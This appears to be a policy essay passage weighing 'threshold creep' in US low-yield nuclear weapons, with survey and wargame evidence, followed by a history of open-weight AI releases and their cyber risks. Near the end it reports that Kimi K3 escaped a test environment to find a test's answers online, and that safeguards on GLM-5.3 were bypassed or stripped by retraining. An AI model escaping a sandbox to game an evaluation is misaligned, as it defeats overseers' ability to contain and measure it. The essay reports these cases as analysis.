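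Amato's appeal to several reviews is weaker than it looks because his own team drafted both the 2018 and 2022 posture reviews, so the two were not independent. The 2022 review also called limited Russian nuclear use a serious danger but canceled the cruise missile, which suggests that one can accept the problem without wanting another weapon. The commission's agreement is stronger evidence because the commission did not have to work from either administration's assumptions.

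Amato also leaves Tilden's central point largely unanswered. He shows in detail why aircraft in Europe might be unavailable, but the deterrence gap depends on what Russian and Chinese leaders expect a president to do, and neither Amato nor Tilden has much evidence about that. Tilden's alternative relies on adversaries fearing a disproportionate response from an unpredictable president. If they guessed wrong, the result might be a far larger nuclear war than the one Amato is trying to prevent.

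### Why critics expect such weapons to invite use

The critics' best-known recent statement is a letter that Senators Markey and Jeff Merkley sent to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on November 24, 2026. Wilkins (2026), in *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*, quotes them as calling tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction." They warned that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable," and urged Hegseth to drop the plans immediately. The Greek magazine Ptisi reported on December 6 that the senators also asked for written answers by a fixed date. According to Kommersant, the Pentagon had earlier refused to give them information about a program to speed up the creation of new weapons.

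Supporters want the warhead to be usable enough that Russia believes the president would fire it, and critics worry that the president really would. Both may be right, because the warhead could make Russian leaders more reluctant to fire first and an American president less reluctant. Its overall effect on the likelihood of nuclear war depends on which effect is larger, and neither side can measure them.

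The "gateway drug" comparison implies creep, with small weapons leading to large ones. There is little support for this in the Cold War record or in the history of the W76-2, which had been in service for more than six years when the senators wrote. Their argument is stronger if they mean that a small nuclear explosion would make a large one more likely.

According to Kommersant, they also wrote that for decades people in both parties who shaped defense policy had considered it madness to prepare for a "limited" nuclear war. That claim is hard to reconcile with NATO's planning for limited use throughout much of the Cold War, or with President Biden's 2024 guidance, which, as Amato notes, stressed weapons suited to responding to a limited attack.

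Another objection is that a country under attack cannot tell which warheads a missile is carrying. The Trident missile that carries the W76-2 usually carries several far more powerful warheads, and it looks the same on radar either way. Russian officers would have half an hour or less to decide what was coming. Supporters answer that a single missile could not destroy Russia's nuclear forces, so Russian leaders would have good reason to wait. This seems right, but it assumes that the leaders would be calm and well informed shortly after the first nuclear explosion in war since 1945. The argument is also weaker for a country with a small arsenal, such as North Korea, which might fear losing its weapons to even a few warheads.

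The SLCM-N would avoid this confusion, since nobody would mistake a cruise missile for the start of an all-out ballistic missile attack. But the Navy fires conventional cruise missiles in many of its wars. Once some of them might carry nuclear warheads, a country under conventional attack could fear that the attack was nuclear. Critics of using tear gas in battle make a similar argument, that soldiers cannot tell it from a deadlier gas.

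Critics also doubt that a limited nuclear war would stay limited. A month after the 2018 review appeared, John Gower, a retired British rear admiral, argued in *The Dangerous Illogic of Twenty-First-Century Deterrence Through Planning for Nuclear Warfighting* (2018) that a return to Cold War principles would increase the risk of nuclear war-fighting. Schelling's point about stopping places supports him, since two sides that had each fired one small weapon would have no obvious limit to observe. Colby hopes to manage escalation, but that requires the enemy to recognize the limit the United States has in mind and to accept it while losing.

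Nobody knows how such an exchange would go, because none has taken place. That uncertainty weakens the confident claims on both sides, but it weakens the case for firing first more than the case for being able to retaliate. A country that starts a nuclear exchange is betting that it can control what follows, while one that has already suffered a nuclear strike faces the risk of escalation whatever it does.

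NATO could also deter a small nuclear strike without a matching weapon, for example by threatening a conventional attack that would destroy the Russian forces involved. Desmaele and Cooper (2026), writing in *International Affairs* about Europe's own plans, argue that much of the discussion relies on outdated Cold War ideas, above all that deterrence requires credible options for nuclear escalation. If NATO replied conventionally, at least one side would still be observing the nuclear taboo. But such a reply might not impress a government that had just broken the taboo, and it would be difficult if NATO's conventional forces were already losing.

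### More weapons, but more willingness?

The American government has moved step by step toward more kinds of low-yield nuclear weapons. In 2018 the Pentagon asked for two, which it described as supplements to the existing arsenal. By 2026 the Navy had one of them and was developing the other, and a Senate committee wanted two more.

Some evidence suggests that the earlier steps helped the later ones. The W76-2 was supposed to fix the lack of a proportionate response. Yet in 2022, with the warhead already at sea, Admiral Charles Richard, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that a "deterrence and assurance gap" existed and that the remedy was another low-yield weapon, one that was not a ballistic missile. This was nearly the same argument that had justified the W76-2. More recently, a Pentagon official testified that the SLCM-N was just "one example" of the regional weapons needed.

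But Richard also cited the war in Ukraine and the growth of China's arsenal, which would have created pressure for new weapons even if the W76-2 had never existed. And the Biden administration did stop after one step, until Congress overruled it.

Whether this amounts to creep also depends on the baseline. Donlevy (2026), in *New Tactical Nuclear Weapons are a Strategic Blunder*, dates the last American involvement in tactical weapons to the cuts that the first President Bush ordered in the 1990s. There has been an increase since the low point after those cuts, though a couple of hundred bombs remained throughout. But today's arsenal is tiny compared with the thousands of small weapons that the United States had in the 1960s, and would remain so with the proposed additions.

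Buying low-yield nuclear weapons reveals little about a government's willingness to use them. A government determined never to fire first might buy the same missile as one that plans to fire first. Russia, for example, kept a large stock through years of war and fired none of it.

Officials' words are somewhat better evidence, but the change in them doesn't prove a greater willingness to use the weapons either. In 2018 the Pentagon denied that it was preparing for nuclear war-fighting, while in 2026 Colby spoke openly of options that a president could rationally employ. Someone who wants to deter an attack has to sound ready to respond, so Colby would probably talk this way whether or not he thought a president should ever give the order.

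The new employment guidance would reveal more, especially if it described when the United States might fire first, but most of it will be secret. Historians may have to wait decades for records and memoirs like those that revealed the Dien Bien Phu discussions. Until then, the most direct evidence about willingness to use nuclear weapons comes from surveys and wargames, in which researchers can vary the weapon's size and see whether people's choices change.

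## Experiments on whether smaller weapons make nuclear use more acceptable

In two recent surveys, people became more willing to use nuclear weapons when they had a less destructive nuclear option. But in the largest experimental wargame on the subject, adding small nuclear weapons to the players' arsenals made almost no difference. None of the main experiments follows people through a long series of small steps, so there is little direct evidence on threshold creep.

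### How strong the public's aversion is

People who hold a taboo in Tannenwald's sense should refuse a nuclear strike even when it would work better than the alternative. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) tested whether the American public holds such a taboo. Participants read that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria that the United States could attack with nuclear or conventional weapons. The nuclear strike had a 90 percent chance of destroying the laboratory. The conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on which version a participant read. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians.

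When the two strikes were equally likely to succeed, fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike. Support for it grew as the conventional strike became less reliable, reaching about half when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. The researchers concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and judges them mainly by their military usefulness.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, then asked about killing civilians. In July 2015 they surveyed a representative sample of Americans, using a scenario modeled on President Truman's choice in 1945. Iran attacks an American warship, Congress declares war, and the president considers whether to send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city (Stanford News, 2017). Sagan later told a Harvard audience that 60 percent of the public supported killing 100,000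 Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Almost 60 percent still approved when the bomb would kill two million (The Harvard Crimson, 2017).

These figures suggest that a less deadly weapon would gain little extra support, because so many people already accept a far deadlier one. But each participant saw only one death toll, and people find it hard to judge such numbers without a comparison.

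Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found a stronger aversion to nuclear use in a 2021 study, also with a representative American sample. According to Peace Science Digest's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* (2022), support fell when participants read vivid information about what a nuclear attack does to people, and when the scenario included an explicit risk of nuclear retaliation. Participants were also more likely to support an attack when the president made the decision. That may help explain the high approval in the Iran survey, since it is easier to approve a strike someone else has chosen than to choose one.

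Koch and Wells recall in *Do Americans Support Using Nuclear Weapons Because They Don't Understand the Consequences?* (Political Violence at a Glance) that General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, told a Senate committee in November 1945 that radiation exposure was a pleasant way to die. He feared that public outrage would make the weapons unusable, and Koch and Wells's results suggest that he had reason to. Calling a weapon "low-yield" might reassure people in the same way, by giving them less harm to picture.

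In many of the surveys that found high support for nuclear use, the enemy can't retaliate with nuclear weapons. An article in Lawfare reports experiments in the United States and India in which 37 to 54 percent of respondents supported a nuclear attack even when a foreign country carried it out, but none of the targets had nuclear weapons. The American weapons proposed since 2018 are mainly for wars with Russia or China, so these scenarios are a poor match for their intended use.

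Opponents of nuclear use in the 2013 experiment mostly feared setting a precedent that would lead to nuclear strikes on the United States or its allies. Sagan and Valentino returned to this fear in a 2025 study, which Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation describes in *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*. They gave participants arguments for and against a nuclear strike together, as people would hear them in a real debate. Most arguments had little effect once participants had read the replies, but the warning about precedent still lowered support, much more than legal or moral arguments did. Some of the public's restraint therefore seems to rest on a belief in something like threshold creep, whether or not that belief is correct.

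### Offering a less deadly strike

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a survey of 2,957 American adults, recruited online in autumn 2024, that reused the Iran scenario with different numbers. Depending on the version, continuing the ground war would kill between 100 and 40,000 American troops, or the story did not mention troop deaths. The nuclear strike would kill either 100,000 or two million Iranian civilians, and in nearly all versions it would prevent any further American losses.

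When the story left out troop deaths, about one participant in seven chose the nuclear strike, regardless of the civilian death toll they had read. When the story put American deaths at 40,000, half chose the strike if it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 36 percent chose it if it would kill two million. The civilian toll made little difference until at least 8,000 American lives were at stake.

Later in the survey, participants learned that the military had revised its plan and was considering two targets in the city. Bombing one would kill about 100,000 people, and bombing the other would kill two million. Every participant could now choose either target or continue the ground war, but half had first considered the deadlier strike and half the less deadly one.

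| Choice | Saw the 100,000-death strike first | Saw the 2-million-death strike first |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear strike, first question | 31.6% | 27.6% |
| Either nuclear strike, second question | 32.2% | 40.0% |
| 100,000-death strike, second question | 28.2% | 34.9% |
| 2-million-death strike, second question | 4.0% | 5.1% |

Among people who considered the deadlier strike first, 169 switched from the ground war to the less deadly strike. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain." The researchers think people switched because 100,000 deaths look much more acceptable beside two million than alone.

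These figures also offer a rough check on creep, the possibility that accepting a small strike makes people readier for a large one. People who began with the smaller death toll were slightly less likely to end up choosing the larger, whereas creep should have made them more likely to. Of the people who first chose the 100,000-death strike, 11.6 percent moved up to the two-million-death strike when it became available, but 9.3 percent switched to the ground war.

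The order of the questions had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Both groups faced the same final choice, but people who started with the deadlier proposal were eight points more likely to choose some kind of nuclear strike, a gap too large to be due to chance. This resembles a bargaining tactic in which someone opens with an outrageous demand so that the next one sounds moderate. Advisers could have the same effect on a president, deliberately or not, by presenting a small nuclear strike alongside an enormous one.

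The survey is weaker evidence about low-yield weapons than it may seem. The number of deaths depended on where the bomb fell, and participants never chose between warheads of different sizes. The "smaller" strike would also have killed about as many people as the Hiroshima bomb, while supporters of low-yield weapons usually have in mind attacks on troops or bases that would kill far fewer civilians. In threshold creep, one accepted act follows another, but in the survey the revised plan replaced the first one, and nobody in the story had used a nuclear weapon by the time of the second question.

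### Whether people reject the deaths or the weapon

Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, tried to separate people's feelings about a weapon from their feelings about the damage it does. In January 2023 they surveyed 1,046 American adults online about a hypothetical war in which Japan, an American ally, was fighting both China and Russia. The United States was considering an attack on an enemy munitions factory. Each participant saw 20 possible strikes in pairs, picked one from each pair, and rated every strike from 1 (strong disapproval) to 5 (strong approval). The researchers randomly varied the weapon, the target country, the chance of success (65 or 95 percent) and the death toll, described as "some" people, "many" or "a massive amount."

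Nuclear weapons came last, behind cyberattacks, conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons and biological weapons, in that order. The statistical results make it possible to work out average ratings for particular strikes. These are for attacks on Russia with a 65 percent chance of success:

| Deaths | Conventional strike | Nuclear strike |
|---|---|---|
| "Some" | 2.90 | 1.78 |
| "A massive amount" | 2.18 | 1.48 |

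A nuclear strike that killed "some" people got a lower rating than a conventional strike that killed "a massive amount." Cutting the deaths raised approval by 0.72 points for the conventional strike but only 0.30 for the nuclear one. This is good evidence that many people object to nuclear weapons as a category, and it suggests that making the weapons less deadly would win over fewer of them than one might expect. Part of the difference may come from the rating scale, though, because nuclear strikes were already rated close to the minimum and a higher death toll could not lower their ratings much further.

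Allison and colleagues also tested whether people will give up the taboo for a better chance of success, and their result was very different from that of the 2013 experiment. When participants had to choose between a nuclear strike with a high chance of success and a non-nuclear strike with a lower one, 76 percent chose the non-nuclear strike. The researchers point out that the enemies in their scenarios had nuclear weapons and that participants saw a wide range of alternatives. The non-nuclear strike was also never as unreliable as in the 2013 experiment, where its chance of success could be as low as 45 percent.

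Michal Smetana, Marek Vranka and Ondřej Rosendorf compared the nuclear and chemical taboos in a 2023 study. They asked 2,350 people in the United States and Britain about a nuclear, chemical or conventional strike in a war with North Korea. Participants recognized that nuclear weapons are more destructive and indiscriminate than chemical ones, yet they were more averse to chemical weapons. This fits Price's view that the chemical taboo never closely matched how much suffering the weapons cause.

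Allison and colleagues found the reverse, although the two weapons differed by only about 0.2 points on their scale. They suggest that Smetana's participants may have associated chemical weapons with "rogue" states. The results may also differ because people judge the weapons differently side by side than one at a time. The ranking seems to depend on how researchers ask the question. Neither survey shows how people would judge the gray-zone chemicals. Allison and colleagues expect that soldiers' use of riot-control agents would provoke little aversion, because governments use them legally on civilians, but they treated chemical weapons as a single category in their survey.

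All of these surveys measure what people say they would approve of, and almost none of the participants will ever take part in the decision. Their opinions may still have some influence. Allison and colleagues cite other experiments in which politicians changed their views on foreign policy after seeing polls, and in which public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support nuclear use.

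### A wargame with and without small weapons

Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, varied the weapons available in an online game called SIGNAL. Three players representing imaginary countries compete for resources and territory over five rounds. All three have conventional forces, and two also have nuclear weapons. In 209 games, those two players' nuclear weapons were all high-yield, and each permanently destroyed six hexagons on the map. In another 216 games, they also had low-yield weapons, which destroyed one hexagon, and weapons that disabled the infrastructure in a hexagon with an electromagnetic pulse.

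Reddie and Goldblum's estimates imply that players used nuclear weapons in about 73 percent of games, whether or not they had low-yield weapons. The researchers repeated the analysis without the last round, because players could fire in that round without fear of retaliation. Players then used nuclear weapons in about 61 percent of games with only high-yield weapons and 66 percent of games with low-yield ones, a difference small enough that it could easily be due to chance.

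They also put similar crises to 208 people in a survey. An adversary planned a military base in a nearby country, an unknown attacker launched a cyberattack, and the respondent's country then faced a nuclear threat. This time the smaller weapons made a large difference:

| Recommended at least once | Only high-yield weapons available | Smaller weapons also available |
|---|---|---|
| Any nuclear weapon | 33% | 64% |
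| A high-yield nuclear weapon | 33% | 20% |

The results give some support to both sides of the policy argument. Some respondents apparently recommended a small weapon instead of a large one, as supporters of small weapons would hope. But the overall increase in recommendations for nuclear use, which critics fear, was more than twice as large as the fall in recommendations for high-yield use.

The survey probably exaggerates the increase, because respondents could recommend as many actions as they liked, and those offered the smaller weapons had three nuclear options instead of one. The effect shrank when Reddie and Goldblum counted only each respondent's top recommendation. About 9 percent put a nuclear option first without the smaller weapons and 15 percent with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

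The game has one clear advantage over a survey because opponents could hit back. A player who fired a nuclear weapon in the second round had to deal with the consequences for three more rounds. That may be why the smaller weapons were less tempting in the game.

But it is hard to learn much about the nuclear threshold from this game, because players crossed it in nearly three-quarters of games, while no government has crossed it since 1945. Players stood to lose hexagons rather than cities, and many were online workers or volunteers from a university laboratory. If people use large weapons this readily, small ones can't do much to increase their willingness. In *Politically unthinkable?*, Michaels (2024) examines the same puzzle in military planning, where nuclear use occurs in scenarios but not in practice. Michaels looks for the answer in the political difficulty of crossing the threshold,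 which the scenarios tend to leave out.

### How officials and experts played

Experts seem to have been more careful. During the Cold War, American officials and strategists played many political-military games, in which teams acted as governments in an imaginary crisis. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) traces these games to the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, where social scientists in the early 1950s wanted to understand how nuclear weapons would affect war and politics.

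In a 2018 study, the political scientist Reid Pauly examined the declassified records of 26 such games. The players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against enemies that had none. This is some of the best evidence on how real decision-makers might behave, because the players knew the subject and had to defend their choices to colleagues, and some held jobs in which they might have advised a president. But expertise alone may not explain their restraint, since SIGNAL games with more players who reported a background in national security were no less likely to involve nuclear use.

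The old games cannot show whether small weapons made a difference. Organizers almost never ran the same game twice from the same starting point, so researchers cannot compare the same crisis with and without a particular weapon. Some games also ended as soon as a team used a nuclear weapon, so they cannot show whether players would have found a second strike easier than the first, which is the question that matters most to a theory of creep.

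### How to test for creep

Russian officials have made many nuclear threats since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and some observers feared that the talk would make nuclear use seem normal. Peace Research Center Prague's *Hope the Russians Love Their Children Too* describes a survey experiment in which Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco asked a representative sample of Russians about using nuclear weapons against NATO countries. They found that opinion had remained stable despite the threats. This is some evidence that threats alone do not weaken the taboo, although people in wartime Russia may not answer such questions candidly. The experiment cannot show how an actual nuclear strike, even a small one, would affect the taboo.

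A direct test would compare people who go through a series of steps with people who skip them. Over several weeks, one group might respond to a succession of imaginary crises. In the first, they would be able to use a very small nuclear weapon against a warship far out at sea, in the next a slightly larger one against a remote air base, and so on toward a strike near a city. A second group would face the same crises with only conventional weapons until the last one, when both groups would answer the same question.

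If the first group was more willing to approve the final strike, that would be evidence of creep. If it was less willing, the earlier strikes would have strengthened the taboo, which Schelling, by 2005, thought possible. The researchers would need to count everyone in the first group, including those who refused every small strike. People who accept the early steps are probably more willing to use nuclear weapons from the start, so counting only them would make creep appear even if the steps had no effect.

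Researchers could tell a third group that their own government had already used the small weapons, regardless of what the participants would have chosen. This would be closer to how real precedents form, because most people hear about a step after someone else has taken it. Researchers should also vary the weapon's yield separately from the number of deaths, which the surveys so far have not done. Otherwise they could not tell whether people were getting used to nuclear weapons or only responding to the casualties.

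Such an experiment would be large but feasible. If about 30 percent of people would normally approve of the final strike, detecting a change of five percentage points would take roughly 1,400 participants in each group. Three groups would need about 4,200 people, only about 1,250 more than the 2024 survey had. Researchers could not recruit that many officials. They could run the same sequence as a wargame with a few dozen, but a group that small would reveal only very large effects.

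## Open-weight model releases from GPT-2 to 2026

AI developers have published the weights of language models since at least 2018, and the models have become far more capable. Each release was usually a modest step beyond the one before. This pattern resembles threshold creep, except that creep weakens an existing rule, and it isn't clear that AI developers ever had a rule against publishing dangerous weights.

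### Is there a norm to erode?

The older norm in the field favors openness. Programmers shared source code decades before the current AI boom, and scientists expect one another to publish their methods so others can check the results. When OpenAI's founders announced the organization in 2015, they said they would strongly encourage its researchers to publish.

The idea that developers should withhold dangerous weights is newer and much weaker. Many companies keep their weights secret, but this is little evidence of a norm, because secrecy also protects their income. The evidence would be better if a developer that normally publishes its models withheld one as too dangerous, and other developers expected it to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found no commonly adopted standard for when to release advanced models openly, so one company could freely publish a model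 that another would consider too dangerous. If a norm is a shared expectation, as Tannenwald defines it, a norm against releasing dangerous weights barely existed in mid-2025.

A release of model weights is hard to undo. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in 2024 that developers who publish weights can no longer see how people use the model or cut off anyone's access. They can take the files down from one website, but people who already have copies can pass them on. Users can also retrain a model cheaply, and some do so to remove its safeguards.

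### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a piece of writing for several fairly coherent paragraphs. It published a small version but held back the full one, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer scientists from Brown University had trained and published a similar model.

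Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating GPT-2's danger to get attention. The model looks harmless by later standards, but nobody could be sure of that in early 2019, and the delay in releasing the full version gave outsiders nine months to study the smaller ones. OpenAI did not say in advance what evidence would have made it withhold the full model permanently.

After GPT-2, OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main language models. In 2020 it sold access to GPT-3 over the internet, which also let it watch for misuse. Outsiders could not tell how much of this change was due to caution and how much to business.

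### Meta and the argument that openness is safer

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for them, but within about a week somebody had posted them online. That July, Meta published the Llama 2 weights openly and let almost any business use them for free.

Meta had reasons for releasing its models openly that were unrelated to the leak. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models are safer because many people can examine them and no single company controls them. He also said that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology, and that publishing models cost it little because it did not make its money by selling access to them.

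Meta tested these models for danger and reported that Llama 3 gave people no significant help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons beyond what they could do with the internet alone. Meta's license banned military use, but the ban was hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Llama models for Chinese military purposes.

### The American decision to wait

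A week after the release of Llama 3.1, the NTIA published a report that President Biden had requested in an executive order, on whether the United States should restrict open weights. The agency recommended that the government monitor the risks and build the capacity to respond, but not impose restrictions yet.

NTIA officials reached this answer by asking about marginal risk. They counted a danger against open weights only if it met three conditions:

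- open weights make the danger greater than closed models do;
- it is greater than the danger from other technologies, such as search engines;
- it comes from future models, over and above the models whose weights are already public.

Commenters as different as Meta, Microsoft and several civil-liberties groups supported this general approach because it keeps the government from banning an open model for something a search engine can do. The third condition lets the baseline move as developers release more weights. To limit this, the report added that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

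The NTIA also identified a weakness in its own policy. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they might find the evidence that would justify a restriction only after the dangerous weights had been released. The government could then restrict only later models.

President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and his administration came to see strong American open models as an advantage over China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, still did some of the monitoring when it later tested the leading Chinese models.

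### DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's return

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a license that allowed almost any use. R1 worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's best models had begun to do about four months earlier. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in a 2024 interview that he saw open source as more cultural than commercial, and that secrecy gives a company only a temporary lead. The technical report released with R1 covered mathematics, coding and reasoning in detail but included no assessment of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer network.

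Within two weeks of R1's release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. In August it published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. This is the best evidence in the early history that one release led to another, but the pressure seems to have been competitive, because nobody at OpenAI claimed that R1 had changed their minds about what was dangerous.

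OpenAI was more careful than DeepSeek had been. In July, it postponed gpt-oss for more safety tests. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they retrained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. Even then, it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but the researchers did not think it substantially advanced the frontier. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

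The method was an improvement, because testing a model with its safeguards in place reveals little about what happens once someone removes them. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards appeared after its release. They objected that OpenAI had measured the model against a shifting standard, using its own internal framework, with no outside oversight of the release decision. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba put out models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

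The criticism is fair for the comparison with other open models, which gets easier to pass each time somebody publishes a stronger one. It is less fair for the "High" level, which does not depend on competitors' releases. Outside experts also reviewed OpenAI's methods, but the company set the "High" level itself, could change it, and alone decided whether to publish.

### How far behind are open models?

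By 2026 the strongest open models came from China. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open and closed models on an index that combines many tests. For each open model, he calculated the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were released.

| Model | Developer | Year | Days behind at release |
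|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 2024 | 71 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 2026 | 175 |

The lag has gone up and down without a clear trend, and Llama 3.1 was almost as close to the frontier in 2024 as K3.1 Pro was in November 2026. But both open and closed models have become more capable. If open models stay a few months behind, anyone will soon be able to download a model that can do what the best closed models do today. Raschka notes that the companies may have had stronger private models earlier, so the lag behind their best work is probably longer than these figures.

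Open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an October 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the best open models matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro after that estimate.

### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (which calls itself Z.ai abroad), scored highest on Epoch's hacking measure. Its release in August 2026 was the closest thing yet to a gray-zone step.

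Zhipu announced the model on August 14 but withheld the weights. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the company said the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned, and that it wanted to strengthen the safeguards before releasing the weights. Meanwhile, only trusted partners could use the model. Zhipu missed its announced release date and published the weights on August 28.

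The developer's own figures showed why it had hesitated. GLM-5.3 scored slightly above two leading American models on a test of finding flaws. On a test of exploiting them, it scored 54.4, up from its predecessor's 24.4, though it still trailed the American models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, in its own evaluation published on October 30, also found that the ability to develop attack code had more than doubled. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet released.

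The two weeks of extra work may not have achieved much. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the American company Anthropic, reported that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, and Anthropic's chief executive argues for caution about open models, so the company had reason to look for problems. But the two governments' evaluations support its view of the model's capabilities, and even strong safeguards would have been of limited use once people could retrain the weights.

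Anthropic's experience also shows how little one company can achieve by restricting access to a model. That spring it had limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, because of its hacking capabilities. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 had made strong hacking capabilities openly available about five months later.

### Kimi, Mistral and Ergo

When Moonshot released its first K3 model, British and American government testers published a joint evaluation in July, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). K3 drew attention again in August for escaping from a test environment to look for a test's answers online.

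Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that no model with open weights, or about to have them, had ever scored so close to the frontier. Before publishing the weights on November 4, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the model would not extend what freely available models could do. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

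| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot gave up some capability for safety, which is rare in a competitive market. Still, the released model solved more than twice as many tasks as K3 had. The cuts brought it from just above DeepSeek's model to just below it, as the company had promised. Under that promise, Moonshot could have released a much more capable model if DeepSeek had released one first.

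The French company Mistral published the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, The Next Web reported. In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Mistral's published safety framework dealt only with screening what users type and included no tests of dangerous capabilities. Such screening doesn't protect a model that people run on their own machines. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1 and pitched it as an American alternative to the Chinese models. Ergo was about six months behind the closed frontier, so it probably added less to the danger than K3.1 Pro had, whatever testing Amazon did.

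In July, the American company Thinking Machines, which released the open models Inkling and Inkling-Small, proposed a more general procedure in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). It recommended asking whether the model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, then choosing the most open option that the evidence supports. Staged releases would give defenders time to prepare, as with OpenAI's release of GPT-2, though the risks would now be more serious.

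### Evidence of harm

The best-documented harm so far is in hacking. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. CyberScoop reported that the attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the agency did not think they were new in kind, and it believed good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

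In a more alarming case, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites public reports that the attacker used a freely available Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

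Neither case proves that publishing weights was the cause. Some of the attackers in Britain's warning were using resold access, which they could have had even if every model were closed. DeepSeek also sells access to its models online, so an attacker can use one without downloading it. Some of these attacks would probably have happened with older tools. But open models make attackers harder to stop. A company can close a customer's account if it notices them using its closed model to break into a bank, but nobody can cut off a person running a downloaded copy.

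There is less to report about biological and chemical weapons, where concern still rests mostly on tests of the models. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open models by mid-2025, but warned against treating that as proof of safety. Harm could come long after a release, and investigators may never learn which model an attacker used.

### Evidence of benefit

The same skills that help attackers also help defenders. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, of which it rated 1,097 medium or high in severity, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit from the model.

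This benefit does not always require open weights. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software while attackers still lacked anything comparable. An open release can't give defenders that head start. But a small company or hospital that isn't on anyone's list of trusted partners can use GLM-5.3 right away.

Most people use open models for purposes unrelated to hacking. The House investigators found that American businesses were adopting Chinese open models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best closed ones. They questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own computers without sending confidential data to its developer, and researchers can study a model's internal workings. The economic value of open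 models is hard to measure, so Özcan and colleagues had to rely on studies of open-source software. One of these estimated that open-source software contributes about 2.2 percent of national income in the long run.

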